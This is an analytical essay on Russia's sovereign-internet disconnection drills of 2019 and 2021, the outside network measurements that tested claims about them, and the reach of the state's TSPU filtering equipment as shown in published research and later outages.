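The officials' case is that testing had to begin on a limited scale. Putin said at his annual news conference on December 19 that the law was meant only to prevent the harm from being disconnected from a global network whose management is "mostly abroad", and that Russia did not intend to close its internet. If that is the aim, it makes sense to begin with test benches and one industry at a time, because cutting off the whole country in the first exercise would have been reckless. Mobile interception is also a reasonable subject for a national security drill, since foreign intelligence services can use the same techniques as bank thieves.

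This defence is reasonable for a first step, but it depends on larger tests following. No drill was completed in 2020, so for some time the December exercise was the only evidence for the claim of readiness.

### The airline check-in failures

On the same Monday, check-in systems failed at several Russian airlines. According to JAMnews, airports in different parts of the country lost passenger and baggage registration, reservations and ticket sales, and staff had to check in passengers by hand. JAMnews attributed the failure to the drill.

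If true, this would mean that a drill on supposedly separate networks had affected civilian life. But JAMnews offers no evidence beyond the date. It does not name the airlines or the system that failed, quote any explanation from an airline or supplier, or describe how a test elsewhere could have stopped airport computers from working.

The Tyumen trial apparently worsened service for ordinary customers, so equipment installed under the sovereign internet law could do accidental damage. An airline system that relied on a foreign server could also fail if an operator blocked the connection by mistake.

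Other evidence, however, suggests that the drill did not cause the airline failure. Sokolov said that the drill was testing the electricity sector and that transport would come later. JAMnews calls the event a "massive Internet crash" but lists only airline services, whereas a fault on the internet itself would probably have hit banks, shops and many others too. The spread of the failure across distant airports is not good evidence of a network fault either, because airlines often share a central booking system, and one fault at the supplier can stop check-in across the country.

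Such faults also happen without a drill. Sirena-Travel, a Russian supplier of booking systems, apologised for a failure of just over two hours on July 28, 2017, which it had caused while replacing hardware during routine maintenance. Sirena-Travel's *Sirena Travel company gives notes about troubleshooting of non standard operating situation* attributes an outage of about half an hour eight weeks earlier to faulty network equipment. In January 2026, a failure of the Leonardo booking system disrupted passenger and baggage check-in and ticketing at Aeroflot, much the same services as in 2019. TASS's *FACTBOX* reports that the state corporation Rostec traced the failure to network infrastructure on the side of the supplier, again Sirena-Travel.

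These cases show that failures of this kind are common enough for one to coincide with a drill by chance, particularly if the drill lasted one or two weeks. They do not show what went wrong on December 23, 2019, when a different system may have been at fault. The supplier's incident log and the drill's timetable could settle the question. If the organisers changed something on a connection that the booking system used, and service returned when they changed it back, the drill would be the obvious cause. Without such a match, coincidence is the better explanation.

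## The summer 2021 drill and what outside measurements showed

The next drill known to have gone ahead ran from June 15 to July 15, 2021. The Russian business news outlet RBC reported it on July 21, and by the next day English-language media were writing that Russia had disconnected itself from the internet. This time, outsiders checked the story against measurements of Russia's connections. The data rule out a nationwide disconnection lasting hours or days but are compatible with several smaller tests.

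### RBC's report and its English versions

RBC had obtained documents from a working group on information security. The group comes under a non-profit organisation called Digital Economy, according to *Media*, a summary on the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. The drill involved the four big mobile operators, the state-run carrier Rostelecom, and two other large carriers, TransTelecom and ER-Telecom Holding.

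The documents seem to have covered the dates, the participants and an August 31 deadline for the final results. The reports of disconnection came from RBC's unnamed sources. The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Successfully Disconnected’ From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021) quotes three of them. One, from the telecommunications industry, said that the drill had "tested the capabilities of physically disconnecting the Russian section of the internet". Another said it was meant to test whether Runet could work despite external distortions, blockages and other threats. A third said that the tests were considered successful for now, but the official results had yet to be evaluated. RBC added that the tests did not appear to have disrupted ordinary users.

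None of the three said that Russia had disconnected, but The Moscow Times put "successfully disconnected" in its headline and attributed the phrase to RBC. The phrase seems to combine two separate remarks, one about testing a disconnection and one about provisional success. Reuters' *Russia disconnected from global internet in tests* (2021) opened by stating that Russia "managed to disconnect" and quoted the narrower remarks further down. It also said it was unclear how long the disconnection had lasted, which assumed that one had happened.

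The state news agency TASS summarised RBC's story in one sentence, which The Russian Reader's *TASS [21.07.21]* (2021) reproduces with a translation. It said the drill had tested the *vozmozhnost* of physically disconnecting Runet. The word can mean either "possibility" or "capability", so it is unclear whether engineers tested this on paper, on a test bench or by actually disconnecting the network.

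RBC's opening may have described the drill in yet another way. A reader's partial translation, posted under Slashdot's *Russia's 'Nonsensical, Impossible Quest' to Create Its Own Domestic Internet*, says the drill tested whether Runet could work while physically disconnected. Testing whether domestic services would survive a cut-off is different from testing whether the state could impose one. The translation comes from an anonymous comment, which is a weak source, but it fits the second of RBC's sources and the official purpose of the law.

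The stronger version was still circulating in May 2022, when the British magazine Prospect wrote in *Can Russia really disconnect from the rest of the digital world?* that RBC had reported the network was "physically disconnected" during the trial.

### The official response

Roskomnadzor neither confirmed nor denied RBC's account, according to ForkLog. Reuters reported that the regulator described the tests as a way to improve the integrity, stability and security of Russia's internet infrastructure. That description closely follows the wording of the 2019 decree on drills and could apply to nearly any exercise held under it.

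Roskomnadzor also mentioned that it had been slowing down Twitter since March with equipment installed as part of the tests. The drill started in June, so the remark must refer to the wider programme of installing TSPU. It only weakly suggests that the filtering equipment played some part in the drill.

Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, said that the Kremlin knew about the tests. He called them timely and said Russia had to be ready for anything. Andrey Lipov, the head of Roskomnadzor, later told TASS that every exercise under the law had succeeded and had shown that the networks were ready to operate "under any external influence", according to ForkLog's *Roskomnadzor reports successful exercises under the sovereign Runet law*. He did not name the participants or explain what would have counted as failure.

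According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the authorities have not disclosed the procedures or outcomes of the drills and have consistently failed to publish the legally required annual schedule. So there is no public record of which networks took part in 2021, whether anyone closed a cross-border link, how long any test lasted, or what stopped working. Outside measurements can show only some of this.

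### How outsiders detect a disconnection

The most useful public record comes from IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), the monitoring project that recorded Afghanistan's shutdown in 2025. IODA belonged to CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, in 2021, and the Georgia Institute of Technology runs it now. It divides internet addresses into blocks of 256, uses a commercial database to assign the blocks to countries, and tracks three signals.

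The first is BGP route announcements, which two public projects, RouteViews and RIPE RIS, collect from networks around the world. Every five minutes, IODA counts how many of a country's address blocks are visible to at least half of the networks that supply this data, according to *IODA* (2024), a blog post from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific.

IODA's second signal is active probing, which uses pings, short messages that most devices answer automatically. IODA pings about 4.2 million blocks worldwide at least once every ten minutes, according to its *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, and records which blocks reply. A ping has to get into the country and its reply has to get out, so this signal can detect filtering.

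The third signal comes from a network telescope, a large set of unused addresses with equipment that records whatever traffic arrives. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, but they constantly receive traffic, much of it from infected computers scanning the internet for others to infect. CAIDA's *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)* describes a telescope on a block of nominally 16.8 million addresses. IODA counts how many different addresses from each country send traffic to the telescope each minute. When a country goes offline, traffic from its infected computers stops reaching the telescope.

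This third signal is the hardest to interpret. A sender can put a false return address on a packet, so a burst of fake "Russian" packets would make traffic from Russia look heavier than it was, and the end of the burst would look like an outage. According to *Chocolatine* (2019), a paper on detecting outages from this traffic, IODA removes many of the suspected fake packets beforehand, using rules that researchers developed partly by hand.

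The signals also react differently to each method of disconnection. Cutting every cable should lower all three. If operators only withdraw their routes, the BGP and probing signals fall, but the telescope may still receive packets because it doesn't need to reply to them. Nationwide filtering can sharply reduce the probing and telescope signals without affecting BGP. According to IODA's guidance, an outage has probably occurred when two or more signals show an abnormal drop at the same time. The cause then needs separate investigation.

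### Russia's signals in June and July 2021

For *Russia's Nonsensical, Impossible Quest to Create Its Own Domestic Internet*, Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, checked IODA's data for Russia over the whole month of the drill. She found few signs of disconnection apart from an apparent drop in unsolicited traffic from Russia around July 5. She concluded that Russia had not physically disconnected and did not appear to have disconnected "virtually" in any meaningful sense either.

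IODA measures often enough to support her. Even a one-hour disconnection would have spanned about twelve BGP counts, six rounds of probing and sixty telescope readings. A cut of a few minutes might have fallen between two rounds of probing or been invisible on a graph covering a whole month, but the organisers would have learned very little from such a brief cut about how Runet works on its own.

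The July 5 dip needs an explanation because a dip in the telescope signal alone could, in principle, mean that someone had cut off Russia's mobile users. The telescope can detect disconnections that probing misses. When Pakistan's government ordered mobile networks to shut down on February 8, 2024, the day of the country's election, the probing signal barely moved because phones on mobile networks typically don't answer pings. The shutdown showed up mainly in the telescope data and in figures on the use of Google's services, and IODA's automatic alerts missed it.

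This probably didn't happen on July 5, 2021, because it was a working Monday and RBC reported no disruption. The same dip could have come from a fault in the telescope, a change in the forgery filters or a large group of infected machines that stopped sending traffic. Anyone with access to the archive could narrow down the cause. If the signal fell for other countries at the same hour, the telescope was probably at fault. If it fell for a single Russian operator, that operator would be worth a closer look. Google's usage figures for the day would be another check.

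Wolff's criticism of the Russian government is weaker than her reading of the data. She found it strange that Russia had "decided to announce" a successful disconnection, and took this as a sign of technical incompetence. But the story came from leaked documents and unnamed sources, and the responsible regulator would not confirm it. A Slashdot commenter pointed this out at the time.

### What network engineers noticed

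On July 28, a week after RBC's report, an engineer who had seen a Business Insider headline asked the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list whether the disconnection had shown up in BGP (Bush, 2021, *russian prefixes*). Christopher Morrow replied that it was odd that none of the companies that usually write about such events, like Kentik and Oracle, had published anything. He wondered whether Russia had left the routes alone and blocked access another way.

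The most useful reply came from an engineer whose company operated in Russia. Snarskii (2021), in *russian prefixes*, wrote that the company had not noticed a disconnection and that its traffic and the number of routes it could see had been normal. This is evidence from one company, but it covers things that IODA does not. The company's route count should have collapsed if Russian networks had lost their foreign routes, and its traffic should have fallen if filters had been discarding foreign packets nationwide.

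Snarskii guessed that the disconnection took place in a laboratory, where somebody dropped the foreign routes and checked whether domestic search engines, mail services and social networks still worked. Another member joked that it was a successful tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario without touching any equipment.

Fedoryshchenko (2021), in *russian prefixes*, thought instead that the organisers had most likely cut off a few important networks to see whether they could function alone. He pointed out that TSPU can isolate a particular network without any change to BGP. He also thought journalists had trivialised the drills by imagining that the state would simply turn off the internet for everyone and watch what happened.

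He also saw a practical use for isolating individual networks. If somebody found a serious flaw in widely used software, the state could take important networks offline at the click of a button while engineers repaired them. Baldur Norddahl had asked earlier in the thread whether isolation would stop a state-sponsored attacker, who could use a connection inside Russia. Norddahl's objection is strong if the whole country is cut off, because the attacker and the target would still share a network. It is much weaker for a single power company or bank, which attackers inside Russia couldn't reach either if the filters also blocked domestic traffic.

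Both theories are guesses, and neither engineer claimed inside knowledge of the drill. But Fedoryshchenko's description of the equipment affects how to read IODA's data. He wrote that the TSPU sits between the point where customers' lines join the operator's network and the equipment that lets many customers share one public address. That sharing equipment may answer a ping from abroad before it reaches the TSPU. The TSPU could therefore cut off many customers with little effect on active probing. The telescope would be more likely to register the change, because infected computers are on the customers' side of the TSPU.

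### The missing check for December 2019

Comparable data should exist for the first drill. IODA recorded Iran's shutdown a month earlier, in November 2019, and anyone can browse its archive of signals by country, region or network. Checking the first drill would be easier than checking the 2021 one because its main day, December 23, is known. The public debate about the first drill relied instead on official statements and the absence of complaints from users. If the signals were flat that day, that would add to the case against a nationwide disconnection, but it wouldn't show what happened at the energy facilities.

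### What a real disconnection looks like

Iran's shutdown of November 2019 is a good comparison because it resembled what English-language media said Russia had done. Most Iranians lost access to the global internet but could still use the domestic network that hosts Iranian websites (Padmanabhan, Dainotti and colleagues, 2019, *Iran’s nation-wide Internet blackout*). The authorities imposed the shutdown on November 16, the day after protests began, and started restoring access on November 21.

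*Report on Iran's internet blackout* (Xynou, 2019) lists three independent sources that recorded the blackout: IODA, Google's traffic figures and Oracle's monitoring service. Nobody had to rely on leaked documents to learn of it. IODA's three signals fell in different patterns because Iranian operators used different methods and carried out the shutdown order at different times.

Even during Iran's 2019 blackout, BGP data alone would have misled an observer at first. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's address blocks visible in BGP was still normal on November 17, when the blackout was already under way. It fell to 62% by November 20 and to its low of 55% a day later. About 440 address blocks, just over a third of those previously visible, had disappeared. On November 25 the share was back to 80%. IODA describes route withdrawal as the main method used in 2019, but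 on these figures some other form of blocking must have caused much of the disruption in the first days.

Iran's later shutdowns affected BGP even less, but they were still obvious from outside. According to Aceto and colleagues' reconstruction, traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC on January 8, 2026, and had almost stopped by 18:45. A longer shutdown lasted from March 1 to May 26. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent test packets to every announced Iranian address block from five cities abroad, and between 96.5% and 97.4% of the blocks did not reply. One silent address is weak evidence of a shutdown, since it may be unused or behind a firewall. But when the authorities restored access on May 26, about 430 blocks changed state within roughly eighteen hours, and tests from all five cities showed the same blocks changing. BGP coverage moved by only 0.2 percentage points over the same period.

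Iran is easier to disconnect than Russia because nearly all of its foreign traffic passes through one state company. A Russian attempt would probably have been slower and patchier, with some operators cut off and others still connected. The disruption should have been less uniform than Iran's and visible in several signals across many networks, but the measurements from Russia in the summer of 2021 show one dip in one signal.

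### How small a test could go unnoticed

The national graph has a limit, however, and a test on a few selected networks would fall far below it. Suppose the organisers isolated a bank and some energy companies that had 10,000 internet addresses between them. Russia has about 44.9 million addresses, so the share affected would be

10,000 ÷ 44,900,000 ≈ 0.00022, or about 0.02%.

In IODA's terms, this is about 39 of roughly 175,000 blocks. If the organisers withdrew the routes to those blocks, Russia's BGP line would fall by 0.02%, or about a tenth of a pixel on a graph 500 pixels high. If they used TSPU instead, the BGP line would not move, and the probing signal would lose at most the same 39 blocks. The telescope might register nothing, since a well-run bank should have few infected computers.

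Even a computer could not distinguish a change of this size from ordinary variation. During Iran's shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, when the authorities left most routes in place, the share of address blocks visible in BGP still varied by up to about 1.7 percentage points. Russia's figures may be steadier, since it has far more networks. But if they varied by the same amount, the organisers could have isolated some 760,000 addresses, 76 times as many as in the example, before the change exceeded that variation.

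The number of people affected could be larger or smaller than the number of addresses. A mobile operator may put dozens of customers behind one shared address, so 10,000 addresses could represent several hundred thousand phones. In that case the best evidence would be customer complaints, and there were apparently none in 2021. A company's internal systems could lose their foreign connections without anyone outside the company noticing.

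IODA also publishes graphs for individual autonomous systems, which are much more sensitive. When the Australian operator Optus failed on November 8, 2023, the probing signal for its network dropped almost to zero. If a Russian bank with its own AS number were isolated, its graph might show a similar drop. But an observer would need to know which of more than 5,000 networks to check, and the organisers never named the ones they tested. An automated search of every network would also turn up many ordinary faults, since the drill lasted a month.

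### Which kinds of disconnection remain possible

The table compares the five kinds of disconnection with the evidence for summer 2021. In the first four rows, the measure is assumed to be nationwide and to last at least an hour.

| Kind of disconnection | Expected effect on IODA's national signals | Verdict for summer 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting all cross-border cables | All three fall | Excluded |
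| Withdrawing BGP routes | BGP and probing fall; the telescope may not | Excluded |
| Filtering all foreign traffic | Telescope falls and probing usually does; BGP may not | Excluded in practice, with help from user and operator reports |
| Switching to the national DNS | None | Possible |
| Isolating selected networks or a test bench | None large enough to see | Possible |

The drill could plausibly have tested the national DNS. Major operators already had to use it by then, and Prospect suggests that the drill may have directed lookups to Russian servers instead of the global system, a change outside monitors could have missed. But a DNS test would not fit well with the account of the source who spoke of *physical* disconnection.

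Selected networks or a test bench fit that remark better. They also match the communications ministry's description of the first drill as work on chosen segments, benches and training grounds. The participation of all the large operators is consistent with this, because each could have contributed a small part of its network, or only staff and equipment.

The word "physical" would also be justified if operators had switched off some cross-border links and left others on. BGP would have moved the traffic to the remaining links within minutes, and users would have noticed little. IODA's BGP signal would also have stayed almost flat, because it measures whether address blocks are visible, not which paths lead to them. In a partly similar case, Iran's state gateway company dropped several foreign carriers, including Rostelecom, on January 8, 2026, but most of the country's routes stayed visible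 through the remaining carriers.

RouteViews and RIPE RIS, the archives behind IODA's count, store the route announcements themselves, including the paths. A researcher could search them for foreign neighbours that disappeared from the routes of Rostelecom, TransTelecom or the mobile operators between June 15 and July 15, 2021, and then came back. Several operators dropping foreign neighbours in the same hour would be good evidence of a coordinated test. Bush asked about these archives on the NANOG list, but the replies in the thread did not include an analysis of them.

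## How much traffic the state can block

Russia did not disconnect in the summer of 2021, but it might have been able to. A government that isolates its country by filtering can cut off only the users whose traffic passes through its equipment. The share of Russia it could have isolated therefore depends on how many networks had TSPU at the time. Several research teams have measured this.

### Blocking before TSPU

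At the time of the first drill, in December 2019, operators still did nearly all the blocking. Roskomnadzor kept a list of banned websites and addresses, and each operator enforced it with equipment of its own choice. In *Decentralized Control*, Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2020) studied this system with the help of Russian activists, who obtained leaked copies of the list. The copy of April 24, 2019 contained 132,798 domain names and 324,695 IP addresses. The team tested these entries from 20 machines inside Russia, then used remote measurements to add more than a thousand test points. Together these covered 408 autonomous systems, which control about 65% of Russia's address space.

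Home internet operators all blocked a large number of the listed sites, but in different ways. Some discarded packets to banned addresses, some gave false DNS answers, and some inspected customers' page requests. Data centres differed from home networks in how much they blocked and how. Ramesh and colleagues had doubted that a government could impose uniform censorship on so many private networks, but concluded that it could do so with cheap commercial equipment.

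Isolating the country through the same operators would have been much harder. The government loses little if an operator adds a banned site to its filter a week late, but during a cut-off, traffic can still leave the country through any operator that is late. Ramesh and colleagues illustrate such delays with Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Even after researchers had warned network administrators directly, the share of vulnerable top websites took three months to fall from nearly 12% to 3%.

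### What a TSPU device does

A TSPU device sits in the path of the traffic, so it can pass, alter or discard any packet on that line. China's Great Firewall, by contrast, mostly examines copies of packets while the originals travel on, and it breaks connections by sending forged messages.

*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) describes how the state's filtering device behaved on home connections in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it normally sends the site's name unencrypted first, and the device checks that name against its list. For most banned sites, it then replaces the reply with a message that ends the connection. For a few, it lets another five to eight packets through and discards the rest. For some social networks, it also has a backup rule that discards everything at once. For a week in early 2022, the devices slowed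 certain sites to 600 to 700 bytes per second, so that a one-megabyte photograph would take about 25 minutes to load. They also blocked the standard version of QUIC, a newer type of connection, for all sites, and can block any numerical address.

Isolation would rely on blocking IP addresses. Roskomnadzor could give the TSPU devices a list of Russian address ranges and have them discard packets going anywhere else. Human Rights Watch reports that EcoSGE, a program that runs on TSPU, can block everything except a whitelist.

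When an official changes the central list, the devices load the new rule without any action by the operators. One command can therefore affect thousands of private networks without changing the BGP record, as with other filtering.

The devices are also reliable. Xue and colleagues sent 20,000 requests that should have triggered blocking and counted those that got through. At most 0.045% got past the address blocking. Blocking by site name failed more often, in up to 2.19% of cases on the ER-Telecom connection. The rate was below 0.3% on the other two connections, where traffic passed through two devices in a row.

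The rules that Xue and colleagues observed would be a poor defence against some attacks. A packet from a blocked foreign address still reached the Russian machine, and the device altered only the reply. This prevents two-way communication, but an attacker can overload a bank's server with junk traffic without receiving replies. The device could probably drop the incoming packets too, since it already drops traffic in both directions for some banned sites. In 2022 Roskomnadzor had evidently configured it to control what Russians could open online.

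### The Twitter slowdown of 2021

On March 10, 2021, Roskomnadzor began slowing Twitter because the company had not removed content the regulator considered illegal. This was the first known use of TSPU on a national scale. Roskomnadzor said the slowdown covered all mobile services and half of landline services.

Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, tested four mobile and four landline connections in Russia and found Twitter traffic slowed on all but one, a Rostelecom landline. The researchers recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter on the unaffected line, then replayed the same data between the other connections and a server at their own university. The speed dropped to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second, at which the image would take more than 20 seconds to arrive. When they scrambled the data so that Twitter's name no longer appeared, the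 slowdown stopped. The test didn't use Twitter's servers, so the cause had to be equipment on the path that reacted to the name.

A public website that let Russians compare their Twitter speed with that of another site collected 34,016 measurements showing large slowdowns, from 401 autonomous systems. The slowdown therefore reached hundreds of networks, but the data cannot establish what share of users it affected, because people who visit such a site probably already suspect a problem. It worked in much the same way on all the connections the researchers examined, whereas under the old system each operator would have done it differently.

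The slowdown also hit sites unrelated to Twitter. Twitter shortens links using the domain t.co, and the first version of the rule applied to any domain name containing those characters, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. Roskomnadzor took more than a day to correct the rule. Another loose rule affected any domain name ending in "twitter.com", including those of unrelated sites, until April 2.

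Many Russian government websites went down on the day the slowdown of Twitter began. According to Global Voices (2021), officials blamed a technical fault at Rostelecom, while commentators suspected the slowdown. The faulty t.co rule is an unlikely cause, because few names ending in .ru contain "t.co". Some other error in the new equipment could have caused the failure, but the timing is the only evidence for it.

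OBIT, a St Petersburg operator, had outages and had to route its traffic around the TSPU equipment to restore service. The slowdown disappeared from the researchers' connection there for two days, starting around March 19.

The tests also showed that the devices can block domestic traffic. All of them were within five hops (steps from router to router) of the user. When a connection between two Russian machines carried Twitter's name, it slowed down just as a foreign one did. Equipment this close to users can cut them off from Russian services too, whereas equipment at the border could only isolate the country.

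On May 17, after Twitter had removed 91% of the disputed content, Roskomnadzor stopped slowing the site on landlines but continued on mobile networks. The summer drill began four weeks later. By the regulator's figures, an attempt to isolate Russia through TSPU that June could have covered mobile users but would have missed about half of landline connections. Operators would have had to change their own routes or filters to isolate the rest.

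### Mapping the equipment in 2022

A year later, Xue and colleagues searched for TSPU devices across the country by using a quirk in how the devices treat packets that arrive in pieces. Requesting banned sites from abroad would not have been enough, because the devices mostly react to connections that start inside Russia.

A sender can split a large packet into fragments, which the receiver puts back together. A TSPU device holds the fragments until the last one arrives and then forwards them, but it discards the whole set if there are more than 45. This limit is unusual, since the default is 64 on Linux machines, 24 on Cisco equipment and 250 on Juniper equipment. The researchers sent each Russian machine one harmless packet in 45 fragments and another in 46. If the machine answered only the first, there was probably a TSPU device on the path.

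Researchers checked the method in two ways. In a sample of a million machines in the United States, only about 0.7% showed a similar limit. In a sample of Russian network equipment, the method's results agreed with a direct test of address blocking in more than 97% of cases.

In the main survey, which began on April 26, 2022, the team tested 4,005,138 endpoints in 4,986 autonomous systems. An endpoint here is an internet address combined with a port, the number that identifies one service on a machine. The team found TSPU devices in front of 1,013,600 endpoints, about 25%, in 650 autonomous systems. In about 70% of cases, the device was at most two hops from the endpoint. They found the devices on 6,871 separate links.

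These figures are lower bounds, and the real coverage of home users was probably much higher than 25%. The method misses TSPU devices that handle only outgoing traffic, which turned out to be common. It also misses devices placed between customers and the equipment that lets them share an address, which is where Roskomnadzor tells operators to put them. Many of the endpoints were also servers, and a port used to manage home routers remotely was over 300% more likely than typical server ports to have a TSPU device in front of it.

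The count of 650 networks, 13% of those tested, is also a misleading measure of how many people are affected. Of the 85 networks in which the team had at least 5,000 endpoints to test, more than three quarters had some endpoints behind TSPU. Small networks often relied on a device in a larger one. In Tyumen, for example, traffic to four small operators passed through a device inside Rostelecom's network. The rules allow this, so Roskomnadzor does not need a device in every network.

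Tests on the three home connections also showed that blocking had become much more uniform. The researchers tested 10,000 domain names that Roskomnadzor had added to its list since January 2022. TSPU blocked the same 9,655 of them on all three connections, while Rostelecom's own system blocked 1,302 and OBIT's 3,943.

The machines that Xue and colleagues rented in Russian data centres showed little or no sign of TSPU blocking. During a cut-off, a Moscow resident might therefore have lost access to every foreign site while a nearby server could still exchange data with one. This gap would matter little for censorship, but it would seriously weaken a defence against foreign attackers, who often target servers.

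Some owners of Russian sites and networks blocked foreign traffic themselves. Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022*, found that 136 Russian government domains, about a quarter of those tested, refused visitors from every foreign country in the study. Another 112 accepted foreign visitors only from Kazakhstan. Some Russian networks also withdrew BGP routes, either to keep foreigners out or to protect themselves from attacks.

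### Coverage since 2022

Roskomnadzor used its equipment much more after the invasion of Ukraine. Russian operators were slowing Twitter by February 26, 2022, and blocking it by March 4, according to *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) by OONI, which collects censorship tests from volunteers around the world. In the five Russian networks with the most OONI tests, the share of results suggesting interference rose from 7–11% before the invasion to 12–21% in mid-March. These percentages depend on which sites volunteers test, so they show that blocking increased but don't measure how much traffic it affected.

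In August 2023 Lipov, the head of Roskomnadzor, said that TSPU covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border connections. New rules that month required operators with connections faster than 10 gigabits per second to send all their traffic through TSPU. Smaller operators had to connect through a larger operator that had the equipment, and exchange points had to install it too.

Lipov's claim is plausible for ordinary users, since the devices were already common near homes in 2022 and operators could lose their licences for refusing. But no independent survey has confirmed it for the whole country, and the devices can cover a connection without controlling it completely. On April 3, 2025, volunteers for the monitoring project DPIdetector found YouTube fully blocked in some regions, partly blocked in others and available elsewhere. Human Rights Watch attributes such differences to the several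 versions of TSPU hardware and software in use. The government may also have chosen to treat regions differently, in which case the differences would reflect policy rather than a weakness in the equipment.

Roskomnadzor can now interfere with services that millions of websites share. In June 2025 the American company Cloudflare reported that Russian operators had been slowing sites that use its network since June 9. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) combines three sets of data, finds a sharp increase in shutdowns, platform blocking and website censorship since 2022, and attributes it to the move from blocking by operators to central control. The advocacy group Access Now, which supplied one of the sets, counts a shutdown only if there is good evidence that a government ordered it, so it probably misses some.

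The evidence suggests that Roskomnadzor could now cut most home and mobile users off from most foreign addresses without asking operators to do anything.

### Seven operators and everyone else

Under the 2019 law, the state could also order operators to cut their foreign links or change their routes. How quickly this would work depends on how many companies have to act. A 2023 report by the state's network monitoring centre, reproduced by Human Rights Watch, lists the largest holders of Russian internet addresses.

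| Operator | Addresses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rostelecom | 11,139,840 | 24.8% |
| VimpelCom | 3,481,088 | 7.8% |
| ER-Telecom | 3,222,016 | 7.2% |
| MegaFon | 2,440,960 | 5.4% |
| MTS | 2,408,704 | 5.4% |
| TransTelecom | 984,832 | 2.2% |
| Novotelecom | 589,824 | 1.3% |
| All others | 20,643,072 | 46.0% |
| Total | 44,910,336 | 100% |

The seven named operators hold

24,267,264 ÷ 44,910,336 ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

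Of the seven companies, the top five alone hold just over half of the country's addresses. All seven belong to the state or to oligarchs, according to Human Rights Watch, so they are unlikely to refuse an order. All but Novotelecom took part in the 2021 drill, so the organisers had to deal with only six companies to involve the holders of about 53% of addresses.

The share of people who would lose access is probably higher than 54%. Mobile operators put many customers behind each address, and small operators often buy their foreign connections from the large ones. If Rostelecom cut its foreign links, a small operator with no other supplier would lose its foreign access too.

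Completing the cut would take much longer. The other 20.6 million addresses belong to thousands of networks, including those of internet providers, companies, universities and hosting firms. If the seven large operators and networks holding 95% of the remaining addresses obeyed within an hour, networks with about a million addresses, or 2.3% of the total, would still have foreign access.

Those networks would not automatically carry everyone else's traffic. An operator normally passes on foreign routes only to its paying customers, and the extra traffic would soon overload a small operator's lines. But Norddahl's objection applies here too, because an intruder could attack the rest of Runet from a machine in one of those networks. A cut that reaches 98% of addresses could therefore censor almost all foreign traffic and still fail to protect Runet from attack.

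The number of operators is falling. Russia had 53,538 valid telecommunications licences in May 2016 and 26,229 in April 2025, although these figures include radio, television and satellite services. In January 2024 the fee for an internet provider's licence rose from 7,500 rubles to 1 million rubles (about $11,700). The state can enforce an order more easily when there are fewer, larger operators, but more customers lose service when one of them makes a mistake.

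### Links across the border

Russia has also lost foreign connections. Networks connect in two main ways. Peers exchange traffic between their own customers, usually without payment, while a provider sells its clients access to the rest of the internet. According to Phokeer, the number of foreign networks peering with Russian ones fell from 3,333 to 2,329 (30%) by July 2022, and the number of foreign providers with Russian clients fell from 157 to 117 (about a quarter).

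*How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering* (Chatzivasileiou, Kornilakis and colleagues, 2024) compared archived routing data and membership lists every three months from April 2021 to October 2023, and found that membership of Russian exchange points and similar facilities fell from 1,355 networks to 1,064. The lists are imperfect; a check of the Ukrainian ones against DNS records found that about 75% of the entries were right.

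Much of the early decline came from Ukrainian networks leaving Russian facilities. In the three months before January 2022, 133 foreign networks left, about 18 times the average rate, and roughly 65% of them were Ukrainian. In a later conference talk of the same title, Chatzivasileiou extended the data to January 2025 and found that Russia still had 5,025 autonomous systems, compared with 5,199 in April 2021.

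Two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped selling access to Russian operators after the invasion of Ukraine, according to *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022). The monitoring company Kentik wrote that no backbone carrier had ever disconnected its customers in a country of Russia's size. The effect on routes was small at first. ThousandEyes (2022) found that on March 8, 2022, Rostelecom was still exchanging routes with Cogent, Lumen's network Level 3 and the Swedish carrier Telia. Chatzivasileiou and colleagues cite a study of five large internet exchange points that found no substantial loss of Russian connectivity up to the end of April.

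*Bharti Airtel starts peering in Russia* (Bhatia, 2024) reports that the Indian operator Airtel had joined the Moscow exchange point and had direct links to 131 Russian networks. The fastest reply from Airtel's address there took 44 milliseconds, too long for equipment in Moscow, so Bhatia concluded that the connection probably ran through London. A link that looks domestic on a membership list can therefore cross several borders, which makes it harder for officials to compile a full register of cross-border links.

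The decline in foreign links leaves the government fewer to cut if it wants to isolate the country, but Russia still has 117 foreign providers, compared with Iran's single state gateway. The decline also makes Russia more vulnerable to the foreign cut-off that the 2019 law was supposed to guard against. It has little effect on blocking by TSPU devices, which sit near users and can discard foreign packets no matter how many cables cross the border.

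Some traffic bypasses Russian operators altogether. A satellite terminal on a foreign service sends its data straight to the satellite, so the state would have to find the terminal or jam its signal. Near a border, a phone may also connect to a mast in the next country. A visitor's phone with a foreign SIM card does use Russian masts, but the local operator normally passes the data to the visitor's home operator, which connects the phone to the internet from abroad. Russian operators could stop this by switching off data roaming. These routes would matter little if the government only wanted to keep most people away from foreign sites, but they would make a complete cutoff very hard.

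### The faults of 2024 and 2025

Accidents probably reveal more about the reach of TSPU than any published drill result. On February 27, 2024, customers of all the major operators had trouble using WhatsApp, Telegram, Viber and Gosuslugi, the government services portal. The next day the Duma deputy Anton Tkachev said Roskomnadzor had caused the disruption while adjusting TSPU settings.

On January 14, 2025, customers of most operators briefly lost access to government websites, Google services and other sites. The operators said the fault was not theirs. An anonymous source who writes a Telegram channel about internet blocking told Human Rights Watch that an update to the TSPU equipment had caused the outage, and that service returned once traffic bypassed the equipment. Although the source is anonymous, the account fits the operators' denials and the sudden failure of unrelated services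 on many networks at once.

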